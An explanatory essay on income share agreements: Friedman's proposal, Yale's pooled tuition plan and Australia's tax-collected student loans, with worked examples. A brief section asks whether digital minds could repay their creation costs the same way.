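# Income share agreements as a model for financing digital minds

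## What it means to sell a share of future earnings

An income share agreement (ISA) is a contract under which a funder gives a person money or training now and receives a percentage of that person's later income, usually for a limited time and up to a maximum amount. Most ISAs pay for education. The economists Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets mentioned in 1945 that people might sell "shares" in their future income, and Friedman turned the idea into a proposal ten years later (Barr 2016, *Milton Friedman and the finance of higher education*). Universities, governments and private firms have since tried versions of it, and US regulators have ruled that the private ones are loans. Some writers have recently suggested that a mind created on a computer could pay for its own creation in a similar way.

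An ISA finances human capital, the skills and knowledge that raise what a person can earn. Economists call it capital because people spend money on it once and earn more for years afterwards, as a firm does with a machine. The economist Gary Becker wrote on Econlib that it is called "human" because people "cannot be separated from their knowledge, skills, health, or values" the way they can from their other assets.

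When a borrower stops paying, a bank that lent money for a house can take the house and sell it, but a bank that lent money for a nursing degree cannot take the degree or the nurse. *Income-contingent loans in higher education financing* (Chapman and Dearden, IZA World of Labor) attributes the lack of collateral partly to the illegality of slavery. Repossession would be a poor remedy even if it were legal, because what a trained person produces depends on their co-operation, as Friedman (1955) pointed out in *The Role of Government in Education*. Students also cannot be sure that they will finish the course or what the qualification will be worth. Private lenders facing that much risk with no security will charge a great deal or refuse, so most governments provide loans or guarantees.

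### Three ways to pay for training

A fixed loan has a balance, an interest rate and a set instalment that the borrower owes whatever they earn. This arrangement is simple but hardest on people whose training does not pay off. According to the IZA World of Labor review, instalments for graduates in the poorest fifth peaked at 98% of income in the United States, and at more than 100% for women in Brazil, Japan and four other countries.

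An income-contingent loan also has a stated balance, but the instalments depend on the borrower's income, and nothing is due when income is low. High earners clear the balance early and stop paying, while low earners pay slowly or never finish. In the public schemes that around ten countries run, the government covers whatever is not repaid.

An ISA has no balance to clear. Four provisions determine what the person pays. The percentage is the share of income that goes to the funder. The income threshold is the income below which nothing is due. The term is how long, or for how many payments, the obligation lasts. The payment cap is the most the person can be required to pay in total. The economists Ritter and Webber (2019) surveyed the US market in *Modern Income-Share Agreements in Postsecondary Education* and found percentages from 1% to 20%, thresholds that for college programmes often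 lay between $20,000 and $40,000 a year, and caps that were usually one to three times the sum advanced. Under every contract that they knew of, a month of work below the threshold counted towards the term as a payment of zero, but under many of them a month of unemployment did not count and could make the obligation end later.

A funder with such a contract holds equity in human capital, which is a claim on a share of someone's earnings. The funder's return rises and falls with those earnings, as a shareholder's return does with profits. The resemblance is incomplete because the cap means that, above a certain income, higher earnings only get the funder paid sooner.

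### A $10,000 example

Suppose a student receives $10,000 and in return owes 4% of all income for ten years. Nothing is due in a year when income is below $30,000, and the student never pays more than $18,000 in total. All four terms fall within the ranges that Ritter and Webber reported. The table compares this ISA with a ten-year fixed loan at 7%, and with an income-contingent loan that also charges 7% but uses the ISA's percentage and threshold to set the instalments. It assumes that income stays level, payments fall at the end of each year, and the fixed-loan borrower never defaults.

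| Steady income | ISA: total paid | ISA: implied interest rate | Fixed loan: total paid | Fixed loan: share of income | Income-contingent loan: total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $0 | −100% | $14,238 | 5.7% | $0, with $19,672 still owing after ten years |
| $40,000 | $16,000 | 9.6% | $14,238 | 3.6% | $13,620 |
| $100,000 | $18,000 | 25.5% | $14,238 | 1.4% | $11,391 |

The implied interest rate is the rate at which the payments, discounted to the day the student got the money, add up to $10,000. The graduate on $40,000 pays $1,600 a year for the full ten years. The graduate on $100,000 pays $4,000 a year for four years and $2,000 in the fifth, then reaches the cap. Much of the high earner's 25.5% implied rate comes from paying quickly. This graduate pays $3,762 more than the fixed loan would have cost, but in half the time, and the cap limits the total paid without limiting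 the rate.

The low earner gains most from the ISA, keeping the $10,000 and owing nothing at the end, whereas the income-contingent loan leaves a balance that has nearly doubled. The ISA and the fixed loan cost the same at a steady income of about $35,600. Above that, the loan is cheaper, by $1,762 for the graduate on $40,000. In *Income Share Agreements*, a RAND study, Zaber, Steiner and colleagues accept that a small overpayment of this kind could count as the price of insurance against low earnings. They still class it as a risk, because students who do not know their future income cannot tell how large the overpayment will be. Under most ISAs, settling early also means paying the whole cap, so the graduate on $40,000 would need $16,400 to settle a $10,000 advance after a year.

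The funder's return depends on how much its graduates earn. With one graduate at each of the three incomes, it advances $30,000 and collects $34,000, a return of about 3.2% a year. Investors seeking a profit typically wanted 12% to 14%, according to Ritter and Webber, so a commercial funder would have to set harsher terms or find students with better prospects.

### Who signs up, and what they do afterwards

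That mix is fragile. Suppose the student heading for $100,000 knows it and takes the fixed loan instead. The funder has now advanced $20,000 and will collect $16,000. Just to recover its outlay, it must raise the percentage from 4% to 5% and the cap to $20,000. This gives the student heading for $40,000, for whom the loan was already cheaper, still more reason to leave. If that student leaves too, the only customer left is the one who will never pay. Economists use the term adverse selection for this tendency of agreements to attract people who expect low earnings.

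Real students do not know their future salaries, and a cautious student might accept a worse deal on average in return for protection. Whether a funder can offer terms that students will accept therefore depends largely on how much they do know. *Opportunity Unraveled* (Herbst and Hendren, 2021) used a survey that asked more than 20,000 first-year US college students in 2012 what they expected to happen to them, then followed up five years later. Students' expectations predicted their outcomes even after accounting for facts that a funder could observe, and students could already foresee roughly half of the variation in later income when they enrolled. On these estimates, a typical student would have to expect to repay $1.64, in present value, for every $1 of equity finance before a funder could break even, which is more than students would accept. The contracts in the study were hypothetical,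 and schools told Ritter and Webber that the students who chose real ISAs looked much like their classmates. But those programmes were small and new, and Ritter and Webber warned that selection could appear later as the market grew.

Moral hazard is the tendency to earn or report less because part of the income goes to someone else. A worker who owes 10% of salary has a reason to bargain for extra holiday or a company car instead of a pay rise. The threshold adds a stronger incentive to keep income down. In the example, a graduate on $29,999 pays nothing and a graduate on $30,000 pays $1,200, so anyone earning between $30,000 and $31,250 would keep more by earning just under $30,000.

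People respond moderately to such steps. In 2019, Ritter and Webber reported little sign of this response in the large government loan schemes, but de Silva (2024), in *Insurance Versus Moral Hazard in Income-Contingent Student Loan Repayment*, found it in Australian tax and census data. Australia's public student loans had a step much like the one above, with payments jumping from nothing to 3% or 4% of total income. Borrowers' incomes bunched just below the threshold, and borrowers under it worked 2–3% fewer hours a year than those over it. The bunching was large among restaurant workers and others who can vary their hours, and almost absent among software engineers.

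Most of this bunching came from borrowers who doubted that they would ever repay in full. In de Silva's model, it falls by 60% if everyone expects to do so. A borrower who will eventually repay the loan only postpones payment by earning less. Under an ISA, a graduate who keeps income below the threshold for a year usually never makes up the payment, so the temptation to earn less should be stronger, except for people who will reach the cap anyway. De Silva nonetheless concludes that the insurance is worth more than the lost work. Moving borrowers from fixed payments to a well-designed income-contingent loan would benefit them as much as a 1.3% rise in lifetime consumption, at no extra cost to the government. An uncapped share of income for a fixed period produced larger average gains but spread them far less evenly.

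### What the funder owns

If a share of earnings works like a share of stock, the funder may look like a part-owner of a person. In *The New "Human Equity" Transactions*, the legal scholars Oei and Ring (2014) called this an "uncomfortable possibility". In *The Corporatization of Personhood*, the law professor Schwartz (2015) examined the question under US law and concluded that the contracts are lawful. Schwartz concedes that the economics differ from slavery only in degree, since an enslaved person owes 100% of their income and the seller of an ISA owes far less. The legal difference is that the seller enters the contract voluntarily and has no duty to work, though they must share any income they earn.

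Schwartz also distinguishes the contracts from peonage, the practice of forcing someone to work off a debt, which Congress outlawed in 1867. This is partly because an ISA has no interest and no fixed sum to repay, so Schwartz argues it is not a debt. That argument is somewhat weaker now that regulators treat private ISAs as loans, although they were applying consumer law. The point about labour does not depend on whether an ISA is a debt.

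What the seller commits to depends on the rest of the contract. Some ISAs require the person to look for work, or possibly to accept a job offer in their field, though Ritter and Webber doubted that these clauses were enforceable. Schwartz expected market pressure to lead to larger shares and more investor control, and wanted legal limits on how much of their income people could sell and for how long.

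### From students to digital minds

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and might have interests of its own. It could be an AI system or an emulation, which copies the working structure of a human brain. Creating one would cost money, and several writers, including the economist Robin Hanson, have considered letting the new mind repay that cost out of its earnings. A creation debt is a mind's obligation to repay the cost of creating it. It could be a loan with a balance or a percentage of income, and in either case other people may have set the terms before the mind existed to agree to them.

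Six questions help distinguish a fair arrangement from an abusive one, whether the payer is a student, an athlete, a child or a digital mind.

1. Did the payer exist and consent beforehand? The student in the example read the terms and signed them before receiving anything.
2. Could they refuse? A signature means less when the alternatives are poor, and some students turn to ISAs because they cannot get an ordinary student loan or have already borrowed the maximum.
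3. Who bears a bad outcome? The funder lost its whole $10,000 on the graduate earning $25,000. Under the fixed loan that graduate would have owed $1,424 a year regardless.
4. Is the claim limited in time and amount? A person can also sign several contracts, each modest on its own, and a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2019 would have limited the combined share to 20% of income.
5. Does the financier gain control over the person? Sending in a tax return every year is a light burden. A duty to take a particular job is a much heavier one.
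6. What keeps the price fair? Ritter and Webber describe a hypothetical school that spends $10,000 per student and charges $12,000, then raises the price to $15,000 once it can offer an ISA. Even a cap equal to the sum advanced, which looks generous, leaves room for a substantial profit. Competition can restrain this only if students are able to compare offers, and Zaber and colleagues found that half of the institutions offering ISAs did not publish the minimum information needed to evaluate one.

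## Milton Friedman's 1955 proposal

Friedman's proposal grew out of a footnote in *Income from Independent Professional Practice* (Friedman and Kuznets, 1945), which examined why American professionals such as doctors, lawyers and accountants earned so much more than other people. In the mid-1930s, professional workers earned, on average, between two and three times as much as everyone else. Friedman and Kuznets estimated that a gap of at most 70% would compensate professionals for paying for years of training and starting to earn late. They suspected that part of the remaining gap existed because many capable people could not get the money to train.

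### The earnings gap of the 1930s

The chapter *Incomes in the Professions and in Other Pursuits* explains where the 70% came from. Friedman and Kuznets assumed that training took seven years and cost $500 a year for fees, books and equipment, and that the trainee could otherwise have earned about $750 a year as an unskilled labourer. Almost half of the 70% compensates for the delay in earning a salary. If the trainee could have earned $1,430 a year doing skilled work, the required gap falls to 55%. They called the estimate "the roughest kind of guess" but thought the true figure could be a good deal lower. An earlier study by J. R. Walsh also suggested that professional training returned more than it cost. On the lower of Walsh's two estimates for law, a law degree cost $16,447 and added $67,784 to the present value of lifetime earnings, compared with stopping after high school.

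Part of the gap came from location rather than training, because professionals tended to live in larger towns, where most people earned more. Between people in communities of the same size, the gap was 85% to 180%, and the lower figure is not far above 70%.

Ability and family background could explain some of what remained. Friedman and Kuznets accepted that professionals were probably abler than average, but they argued that many equally able people could not pay for the training. If those people could enter, their competition would push professional pay down. A professional's child also had advantages that a loan does not provide, such as knowing which careers were open and having contacts who could help at the start.

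Medicine had a further barrier, which was the difficulty of getting into medical school. Friedman and Kuznets found that physicians earned about 32% more than dentists, although their longer training justified a difference of no more than 17%. They attributed the rest to this barrier. The schools turned down 40% to 50% of applicants in a typical year, and about a third of all applicants never got in. Those people needed a place more than money, so better finance would not have removed this part of the gap.

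The evidence therefore supports the claim that too few people trained, but it shows less clearly how far a lack of money was the cause. Friedman and Kuznets called their conclusion tentative. Ten years later, Friedman was more confident and wrote that differences in ability could not explain "anything like the whole" of the extra return.

In the footnote, Friedman and Kuznets considered why investors did not finance training. A person who borrows to pay for training is in effect selling a bond. The investor can at best get the money back with interest, and will lose some or all of it if the borrower does badly. Friedman and Kuznets pointed out that people could instead sell "stock" in themselves by promising a fixed proportion of their future earnings. An investor who bought stock in many people could offset losses on some with gains on others. The two economists admitted that the analogy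 might seem "fantastic" at first, and did not turn it into a proposal.

### From a loan to a share

Friedman made his proposal in 1955, in an essay mostly about schools. He thought government should pay for children's general education because everyone benefits from living among educated citizens. But he saw vocational and professional training as an investment like any other, and thought the people trained should pay for it because they receive the benefit as higher pay.

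This investment could not be financed like other investments. A lender had no collateral in what Friedman called a "non-slave state". He considered slavery economically inefficient, "all ethical considerations aside", because output depends on the worker's co-operation. Collecting money from a person over many years also costs more than collecting on a building.

Results also vary widely, and Friedman thought this was due less to death and disability than to differences in ability, energy and luck. In the figures he and Kuznets had collected, physicians earned about $4,100 a year on average in the early 1930s, but of the 1,500 or so in the sample, 261 earned less than $500 in 1934, and 25 of those made a loss. Three earned more than $40,000. A physician's income relative to colleagues also changed little from year to year, so someone who earned little could not count on a good year to make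 up for it.

A lender facing such results has to recover its losses from the borrowers who succeed. Suppose it wants to earn 5% a year on twenty-year loans, and half of its borrowers will never repay anything. Each of the others must cover the cost of two loans, which requires an interest rate of about 15%. Friedman expected such rates to break the usury laws, which limit the interest lenders may charge. The rates would also put off borrowers with other property, who might have to sell it to repay the loan.

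Businesses with uncertain prospects can raise money by selling shares. Friedman proposed that an investor could similarly "buy" a share in a person's earning prospects by paying for their training in return for a specified fraction of their later earnings. Investors would get back more than they spent on people who did well, which would cover their losses on people who did not.

Friedman mentioned one case, Sweden, that did not fit his explanation well. He had heard that fixed loans were a very common way of paying for university there, apparently at moderate interest rates. He guessed that graduates' incomes varied less in Sweden than in the United States, but conceded that this might not be the main reason, and that other obstacles to lending might be easier to remove. The case for equity is weaker if ordinary loans can work once those obstacles are gone.

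### The public scheme

Friedman preferred private investors to do this, but thought that government could step in if they did not. He objected to subsidies, the usual form of government help, on two grounds. If taxpayers bear the cost, people will train even when training raises their pay by less than it costs. Government would then have to ration the places, and those who got one would earn more at other people's expense.

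Under Friedman's scheme, a public agency would offer money for training to anyone who met a minimum standard. It would limit the sum per year and the number of years, and the trainee would have to spend the money at a recognised institution. For each $1,000 advanced, the trainee would pay x percent of earnings above y dollars in every later year. Friedman wanted y to equal roughly what people earned without the training, and x to be just high enough for the scheme to pay for itself.

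The trainee owes a share only of earnings above y, so the payment rises gradually from zero. Unlike in the earlier ISA example, it doesn't jump at the threshold, and nobody loses money by earning a little more. Friedman's contract has no payment cap and no final date.

Friedman did not write out a formula for x, but his description implies one. Suppose that the agency advances $1,000 to each of a large group of trainees. Let M be the mean amount by which their yearly earnings exceed y, counting anyone who earns less than y as zero. The agency then collects x × M per trainee per year. It must discount these payments, because money that arrives in ten years is worth less than money today. The annuity factor, A, is the present value of $1 a year for the length of the contract. For T years at an interest rate of r,

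A = (1 − (1 + r)^−T) / r

The scheme pays for itself when the present value of the payments equals the sum advanced:

x × M × A = 1,000, and therefore x = 1,000 / (A × M)

For a 20-year contract at 5% interest, A is about 12.46. If half of the trainees earn $40,000 above y and the other half earn y or less, M is $20,000, so x = 1,000 / (12.46 × 20,000), or about 0.4%.

A trainee who takes $10,000 on these terms owes 4% of earnings above y. A successful trainee pays about $1,605 a year, or some $32,100 over the 20 years. Under the 15% fixed loan described above, the same trainee would also pay $1,605 a year. The share mainly helps people who do less well. The unsuccessful half pay nothing, whereas they would default on the loan. A trainee who earned only $10,000 above y would pay about $401 a year instead of $1,605.

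The value of x depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

| Assumptions | x for each $1,000 | Successful trainee's yearly payment on $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years, 5% interest, half succeed | 0.40% | $1,605 |
| 40 years instead of 20 | 0.29% | $1,166 |
| 7% interest instead of 5% | 0.47% | $1,888 |
| One-third succeed instead of half | 0.60% | $2,407 |

The last row could result from adverse selection. If half of the people who will succeed pay for their training another way, only a third of the remaining trainees will succeed. The agency must then raise x by half.

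Friedman's partial answer was to vary the terms. He thought that x and y should in principle differ between people whose earnings an agency could predict to differ, just as life insurers charge different premiums to groups with different life expectancies. Pave, a private US company whose website let people sell shares of their income to wealthy investors, later did something similar. It forecast each person's income from facts such as their school, subject and test scores. In Schwartz's example, someone Pave expected to earn $200,000 a year for ten years could raise $14,047 for each 1% of income, and someone it expected to earn $50,000 could raise $3,512. To raise $10,000, the first person would give up 0.71% of income and the second 2.85%.

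In dollars, both would expect to pay about $1,424 a year. This pricing reduces adverse selection, but it also stops people with good prospects from subsidizing people with poor ones. The contract then insures people only against results that nobody could predict when they signed.

### "Partial slavery"

Friedman wrote that there seemed to be "no legal obstacle" to private contracts of this kind, even though they were economically equivalent to buying a share in someone's earning capacity "and thus to partial slavery". He did not develop the comparison, and turned next to administrative costs.

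The comparison holds for the investor's claim on income, and Schwartz also sees only a difference of degree there. Someone entitled to 4% of a trained person's future earnings owns 4% of the present value of those earnings.

But a slaveholder also has command over the person, and can dictate their work, punish refusal, prevent escape and sell them. Friedman's investor can do none of these things. The trainee chooses the job and the hours, may stop working altogether, and owes nothing in a year without earnings. Friedman's argument for equity starts from lenders' lack of this kind of power over borrowers, and investors do not gain it under his contract either. His phrase therefore describes the investor's financial position but leaves out most of what makes slavery wrong.

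The distinction matters in US law too. The Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery and involuntary servitude, and the Supreme Court has interpreted involuntary servitude as labour compelled by physical or legal coercion. In *Bailey v. Alabama*, which Schwartz discusses, a worker took a $15 advance, agreed to work for a year at $12 a month, and promised to repay the advance from his wages at $1.25 a month. He broke the contract, and a court sentenced him to hard labour under a state law that made this a crime. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction but, in Schwartz's reading, found nothing wrong with exchanging an advance for a share of later pay. US courts will not order someone to work for a particular employer, even if they promised to, and the employer can only claim damages.

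An investor could still try to obtain by contract some of the control that Friedman's version leaves out. Gillespie (2020) argues in *Taking the Reins* that investors should have some control, within limits, over the students they finance. The size of the share also matters. Someone who owed 90% of all earnings for life, with no threshold, would have no master but would have to work mostly for another person's benefit to live. Friedman's scheme avoids this by exempting earnings below y, but he set no maximum for x or for the total share of income a person could sell.

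Friedman was probably too optimistic about the law in general. Even if these contracts are not slavery, other rules can obstruct them. He noted that legal restrictions might keep life insurance companies, which he thought best suited to the business, from investing in people. In *Student Loan Derivatives*, Leff and Hughes (2016) still saw legal and practical problems with private ISAs.

### The difficulties Friedman expected

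Friedman thought that administrative cost was probably the main reason nobody was selling these contracts, despite their potential benefit to both sides. An investor would have to keep track of people who moved around the country and get accurate statements of their income for decades. He also suspected prejudice, since people were reluctant to compare investing in a human being to investing in a machine, and might condemn even voluntary contracts "irrationally".

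Friedman nevertheless expected the first firms in the market to earn enough to justify heavy administrative costs. They could choose the most promising students and advertise them, so that "Training financed by XYZ Insurance Company" became a mark of quality that attracted customers. A public agency operating alongside these firms would lose many of the high earners whose payments it needed.

Government could collect more cheaply because people already report their earnings for income tax. Friedman wanted the federal government to run any public scheme because a single state, like an insurance company, would have trouble tracking people who moved away. Even a federal agency would struggle to collect from someone who emigrated. In the example above, a successful trainee who took $10,000 would save $1,605 a year by emigrating and refusing to pay, while an unsuccessful one would save nothing,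 so the scheme would lose its best payers. Friedman did not think this was a serious problem, because income tax already gave high earners a much stronger reason to leave.

He worried more about politics. An agency would have to estimate x and y from rough data, and politicians would be tempted to set them at popular levels. A small change can turn the scheme into a subsidy. If a legislature raised y by $10,000 in the example without changing x, each successful trainee would pay a share of $30,000 instead of $40,000. The agency would then recover only three-quarters of what it had advanced, and taxpayers would cover the rest. Friedman called this "the really serious problem", and it was one of his reasons for preferring private investors.

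The last difficulty is that the investor's share applies only to money, not to the other rewards of a job. Friedman's example was a doctor choosing between medical research and private practice. Suppose the doctor enjoys research enough to choose it unless private practice pays at least $20,000 a year more, and practice pays $20,500 more. A doctor with no obligation to anyone goes into practice, but one who owes 4% of earnings would keep only $19,680 of the difference and therefore chooses research.

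This draws people towards work with non-monetary rewards. Friedman counted that as a distortion because the doctor's choice no longer reflects the full difference in pay. Researchers also pay less into the fund because they earn less than practising doctors, so the agency has to raise x for everyone, and the higher charge discourages some people from training at all.

Friedman gave a simpler example of the same problem. A worker who would do an extra task for no less than $5 will refuse it if 10% of the money goes to someone else, because that leaves only $4.50. This is a form of moral hazard, and income tax causes it too. He thought fixed loans might reduce the problem but would not eliminate it, since borrowers who chose enjoyable, badly paid work would default more often.

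By contrast, an investor with a share of the doctor's income earns more if the doctor goes into private practice, and so has reason to avoid students who want to do research, or to charge them a higher percentage. Pave's prices had this effect, because anything that lowered someone's forecast income raised the percentage they had to give up. Friedman's distortion affects the job choices of people who have already signed, whereas this one can prevent people from getting acceptable terms. An investor with control over the student's career could insist on private practice.

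### What governments took from it

Barr describes Friedman's essay as the first worked-out proposal for income-contingent repayments, in which what people pay for their training depends on what they later earn. This part of the idea has been influential. Schwartz also traces the idea of the income-contingent student loan to Friedman, but notes that nobody fully adopted the equity contract for education until private firms began to offer it decades later.

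Yale University tried a pooled plan in the 1970s, and Australia later set up loans that it collects through the tax system. Friedman had visited Australia in 1975 and 1981. In *Milton Friedman* (2015), a collection of essays in his honour from the Centre for Independent Studies, Mark Harrison examines how far the Australian scheme put Friedman's proposals into practice.

Under Friedman's plan, successful trainees would cover the losses on those who earned little by paying back more than they had received. With public income-contingent loans, taxpayers usually cover those losses, as they would have under the subsidies Friedman wanted to avoid.

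## Yale's pooled plan and Australia's tax-collected loans

Yale University began lending to students against a share of their future income in 1971. It had run deficits for five years and wanted to raise tuition without turning away people who could not pay. The Ford Foundation had tried to organise a joint experiment with 22 institutions, but they could not agree on plans in time. Yale went ahead anyway, and Duke University started a smaller scheme. Yale's staff explained their plan to other universities that November, and *The Yale Tuition Postponement Seminar* (Yale University, 1972) records what they said. Their chief economic adviser was James Tobin, who later won a Nobel Prize.

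The Tuition Postponement Option covered only increases in tuition, which made up at most about a quarter of a first-year student's total bill. For each $1,000 postponed, the graduate owed 0.4% of yearly income for up to 35 years, so someone who postponed $5,000 owed 2%. Married graduates who filed joint tax returns paid on their own income or half of the couple's, whichever was higher. A graduate who stayed at home while a spouse earned $20,000 therefore paid on $10,000.

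The plan had no income threshold. Everyone owed at least $29 a year per $1,000 borrowed, or $1,015 over 35 years, so even the lowest earner had to repay the sum borrowed, though without interest. A graduate could leave the plan early by paying 150% of the sum borrowed, plus interest on the whole 150%. This buy-out price also capped total payments, because anyone whose regular payments reached it owed nothing more.

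### A debt shared by the whole cohort

Yale put everyone who started paying in the same year into a cohort with a joint debt, whereas under Friedman's scheme a trainee's obligation did not depend on what other trainees paid. The cohort's debt consisted of the postponed sums, the interest that Yale paid its banks, and an administrative charge of up to one percentage point. Members paid until the cohort had cleared the debt. Yale would bear any loss that remained after 35 years, but its computer model predicted that a typical cohort would finish paying in 26 or 27.

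Tobin saw this as insurance. Undergraduates cannot know whether they will become corporate tax lawyers or work for poor clients, but a university can predict the average income of a large group fairly well. He also compared the plan to selling stock, but noted that investors pay more for shares in a promising company, whereas Yale offered every student the same terms. He warned of adverse selection if Yale offered ordinary loans as well. Students could still withdraw shortly before graduation, when they knew more about their prospects, by repaying the sum with interest.

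The Harvard Crimson's *Yale Plan Opens Option* (1971) reported that 1,350 students, nearly a quarter of the university, joined the plan in the first semester and borrowed $1 million. Yale saw no sign that arts students were joining while future doctors and lawyers stayed away.

A simplified cohort of 100 graduates, each of whom postponed $1,000, shows what could go wrong. At the start, 25 earn $25,000, 50 earn $13,000 and 25 earn $8,500, and all incomes then rise at the same rate. The debt grows 3% a year faster than incomes, as Yale assumed. Dollar amounts are present values at the plan's interest rate, so a graduate who pays $1,000 has covered exactly their own debt.

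| Case | Years until the cohort is free | High earner pays | Middle earner pays | Low earner pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays | 27 | $1,500 | $942 | $616 |
| One in ten middle and low earners defaults | 31 | $1,500 | $1,047 | $684 |
| One in five middle and low earners defaults | 35, and Yale loses about $3,200 | $1,500 | $1,117 | $731 |
| One in five defaults, but there is no payment cap | 29 | $1,901 | $989 | $646 |

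The middle and low figures are for people who keep paying. As defaults rise, these graduates pay for longer, while the high earners pay $1,500 in every case that has a cap. The present value is the same whether they pay it on the first day or in regular instalments over about 20 years.

The payment cap caused the plan's problems because it kept the highest earners from sharing the cost of defaults. Accounts of the plan usually blame early buy-outs instead. Sablik (2020), in *Education without Loans*, writes that wealthier graduates and people who had borrowed little bought their way out, and that those who remained either stopped paying or paid for decades while the debt grew. But leaving early did not in itself deprive the cohort of money, since nobody could owe more than the buy-out price.

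Yale could not simply remove the cap. Tobin wanted it low enough to keep future high earners in the plan and high enough to make up for the low earners, and he admitted that nobody knew whether 150% achieved both.

Interest rates were another danger. Yale borrowed short term, at rates linked to the prime rate that banks charge their best customers. Tobin considered this cautious because he expected high interest rates to coincide with fast-rising incomes. But the prime rate passed 20% in 1980, and incomes did not keep up. In the example, if the debt grows 4% a year faster than incomes instead of 3%, the cohort needs 33 years to repay it even when nobody defaults. At 5%, the cohort does not repay it within the 35-year limit.

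### How Yale ended it

Defaults were a problem early on. West (1976), in *The Yale Tuition Postponement Plan in the mid-seventies*, called the high default rate "the most dangerous weakness" of such loans. Yale stopped offering the plan in 1978, after about 3,300 people had joined. By then, federal student aid had become more generous, and Yale was struggling to keep in touch with graduates and get them to disclose their incomes, according to *The Yale Tuition Postponement Option*, a blog post by the consultancy Higher Education Strategy Associates.

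The existing cohorts kept paying. The Yale Daily News described thousands of furious alumni and threats of lawsuits. In 1999, Yale agreed to stop collecting in 2001 from everyone who had paid regularly, several years before most cohorts were due to finish. It also refunded the extra that people had paid because of a 1986 change in tax law. Yale's president said the experiment had good intentions but "several design flaws". One man who had dropped out and defaulted said Yale wanted more students from poorer families "but didn't want to pay for it".

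Not every participant regretted joining the plan. Blair Levin transferred to Yale in the 1970s and described his experience in *How Yale's 'Failed' Income Share Experiment Worked for Me* (RealClearEducation, 2018). He wrote that the plan made Yale possible and let him take lower-paid public-interest work after law school, though he thought he had probably paid more than he would have on an ordinary loan. He also remembered owing nothing when his income fell below a threshold, but Yale's published terms required a minimum payment every year.

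Miguel Palacios, a finance professor who co-founded a company that funds ISAs, told Sablik people learned from Yale that "making someone's payments contingent on what others pay is a bad idea". But insurance requires somebody to cover the losses. Yale assigned those losses to a few hundred classmates in each cohort, who could see that they were paying for people who had stopped paying.

### Australia's loans

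Under Australia's student loan scheme, taxpayers bear the losses and the tax office collects repayments. The economist Bruce Chapman designed the Higher Education Contribution Scheme (HECS), which began in 1989, when the government reintroduced university charges after fifteen years. Students could pay the charge, initially A$1,800 a year, immediately or defer it. HECS is now part of the Higher Education Loan Program (HELP). By 2023, the annual charge for a subsidised place ranged from A$4,124 to A$15,142, depending on the course.

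Each borrower has an individual balance, which rises with inflation but carries no interest beyond that. Since 2023 it has risen with prices or wages, whichever grow more slowly. For most of the scheme's history, the yearly payment followed the rule

payment = the smaller of (rate × total income) and (remaining balance)

The repayment rate was zero below an income threshold and rose in steps above it. Employers withhold the money from wages during the year, and the tax office deducts it from the loan balance after the borrower files a tax return. The tax office already has the information that Yale had to request from its graduates. Payments continue until the balance reaches zero or the borrower dies, and bankruptcy does not cancel the debt.

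Under Australia's system, people pay for others' defaults only through their taxes, but the cost is substantial. A 2004 forecast cited by de Silva put the share of outstanding balances that would never be repaid at about a quarter. Of the borrowers who had debt at age 22 in 1991, about 15% still had some at age 50.

The rule's main flaw was that the rate applied to all income, including the part below the threshold. Chapman and Andrew Leigh, in *Do very high tax rates induce bunching?*, calculated that the effective tax rate at the threshold could be as high as 76,000%, so one extra dollar of income could trigger a bill of about A$760. Norton (2024), in *Why does the Universities Accord final report suggest repaying HELP debt*, points out that England and New Zealand copied Australia's loans but charged only on income above the threshold. The Universities Accord, a government-commissioned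 review of higher education, recommended that Australia do the same.

Parliament made the change in 2025. In 2025–26, the first year of the new rules, a borrower paid nothing on income up to A$67,000, 15% of income between A$67,000 and A$125,000, and 17% of income above that. From about A$179,000, where both methods give the same result, the payment was 10% of total income. The government adjusts the thresholds each year. Someone earning A$70,000 paid A$450, compared with A$1,750 the year before. Payments no longer jump when income crosses the threshold, but borrowers above it now repay at least 15% of each extra dollar, in addition to income tax, until they reach the top band.

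The same law cut every balance by 20%, removing about A$16 billion of debt from some three million people. Because instalments depend on income, the cut lets borrowers finish repaying sooner but doesn't lower their next instalment. It is worth most to people who owe a lot and will eventually repay it. Borrowers who would never clear even the reduced balance gain nothing.

England protects such borrowers by setting an end date. Students who started between 2012 and 2023 pay 9% of income above a threshold, and the government writes off whatever remains after 30 years. For those who started later, the threshold is lower and the write-off comes after 40 years, so more of them will repay in full.

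### What borrowers did at the threshold

De Silva found that some Australian borrowers kept their incomes just below the old repayment threshold, and used a change in the rules to establish the cause. In 2005, Australia raised the threshold from about A$26,000 to A$35,000 for both existing and new borrowers. De Silva had tax records for all four million people who held HELP debt at some point between 1991 and 2019, and could compare their incomes before and after the change.

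When the threshold moved, the cluster of incomes vanished from the old threshold and appeared just below the new one. It would have stayed in place if people had clustered there for another reason, such as a habit of reporting round numbers. The incomes of people without student debt showed no change around either threshold.

Some of these borrowers may have misreported their income instead of working less. But wages, which employers report to the tax office, also showed substantial clustering. Among hospitality workers, who can easily change their hours, 80% more earned just below the threshold than just above it. The difference was only 5% among information technology professionals. In the 2016 census, borrowers below the threshold said they worked shorter hours, but de Silva did not use this evidence to estimate the model because it was self-reported.

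How much a borrower gains by staying below the threshold depends on whether they will repay later. At the 2005 threshold, doing so saved about A$1,400 that year. If p is the probability of paying that sum next year instead, and r is how far the borrower's own interest rate exceeds the rate on the loan, the real gain is

(1 − p / (1 + r)) × A$1,400

With r at 5%, a borrower who will certainly pay next year gains only A$67, one with a 50% chance of paying gains A$733, and one who will never pay gains the full A$1,400. This fits the finding that people with larger debts clustered more.

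Even borrowers who expect to repay in full may cluster below the repayment threshold because they want the money now. Clustering was about twice as common among people with the least retirement savings as among those with the most, and borrowers below the threshold spent a larger share of their income on housing. In de Silva's model, 40% of the clustering would remain if everyone expected to repay in full, and this need for cash accounts for it.

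The overall response was moderate. Many borrowers stayed just above the threshold, where earning slightly less would have given them more money and more free time. The model accounts for this by assuming that only about one in five can adjust their hours in a given year, and that adjusting costs them the equivalent of 1% of average earnings. It estimates that people who can adjust would work about 1% more if their hourly pay temporarily rose by 10%.

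De Silva then compared that cost with the value of the insurance. The published study estimates that replacing fixed repayments with a well-designed income-contingent loan would bring a benefit equal to 0.8% of lifetime consumption, at no extra cost to the government, down from 1.3% in the working paper. Moral hazard still affects the design. In the working paper, the best threshold would be 40% higher if borrowers did not respond to it. The estimates treat what people study and how much they borrow as fixed, but new students might borrow more if they expected to repay less. The estimates are therefore a better guide to restructuring existing debts than to designing a scheme for new students.

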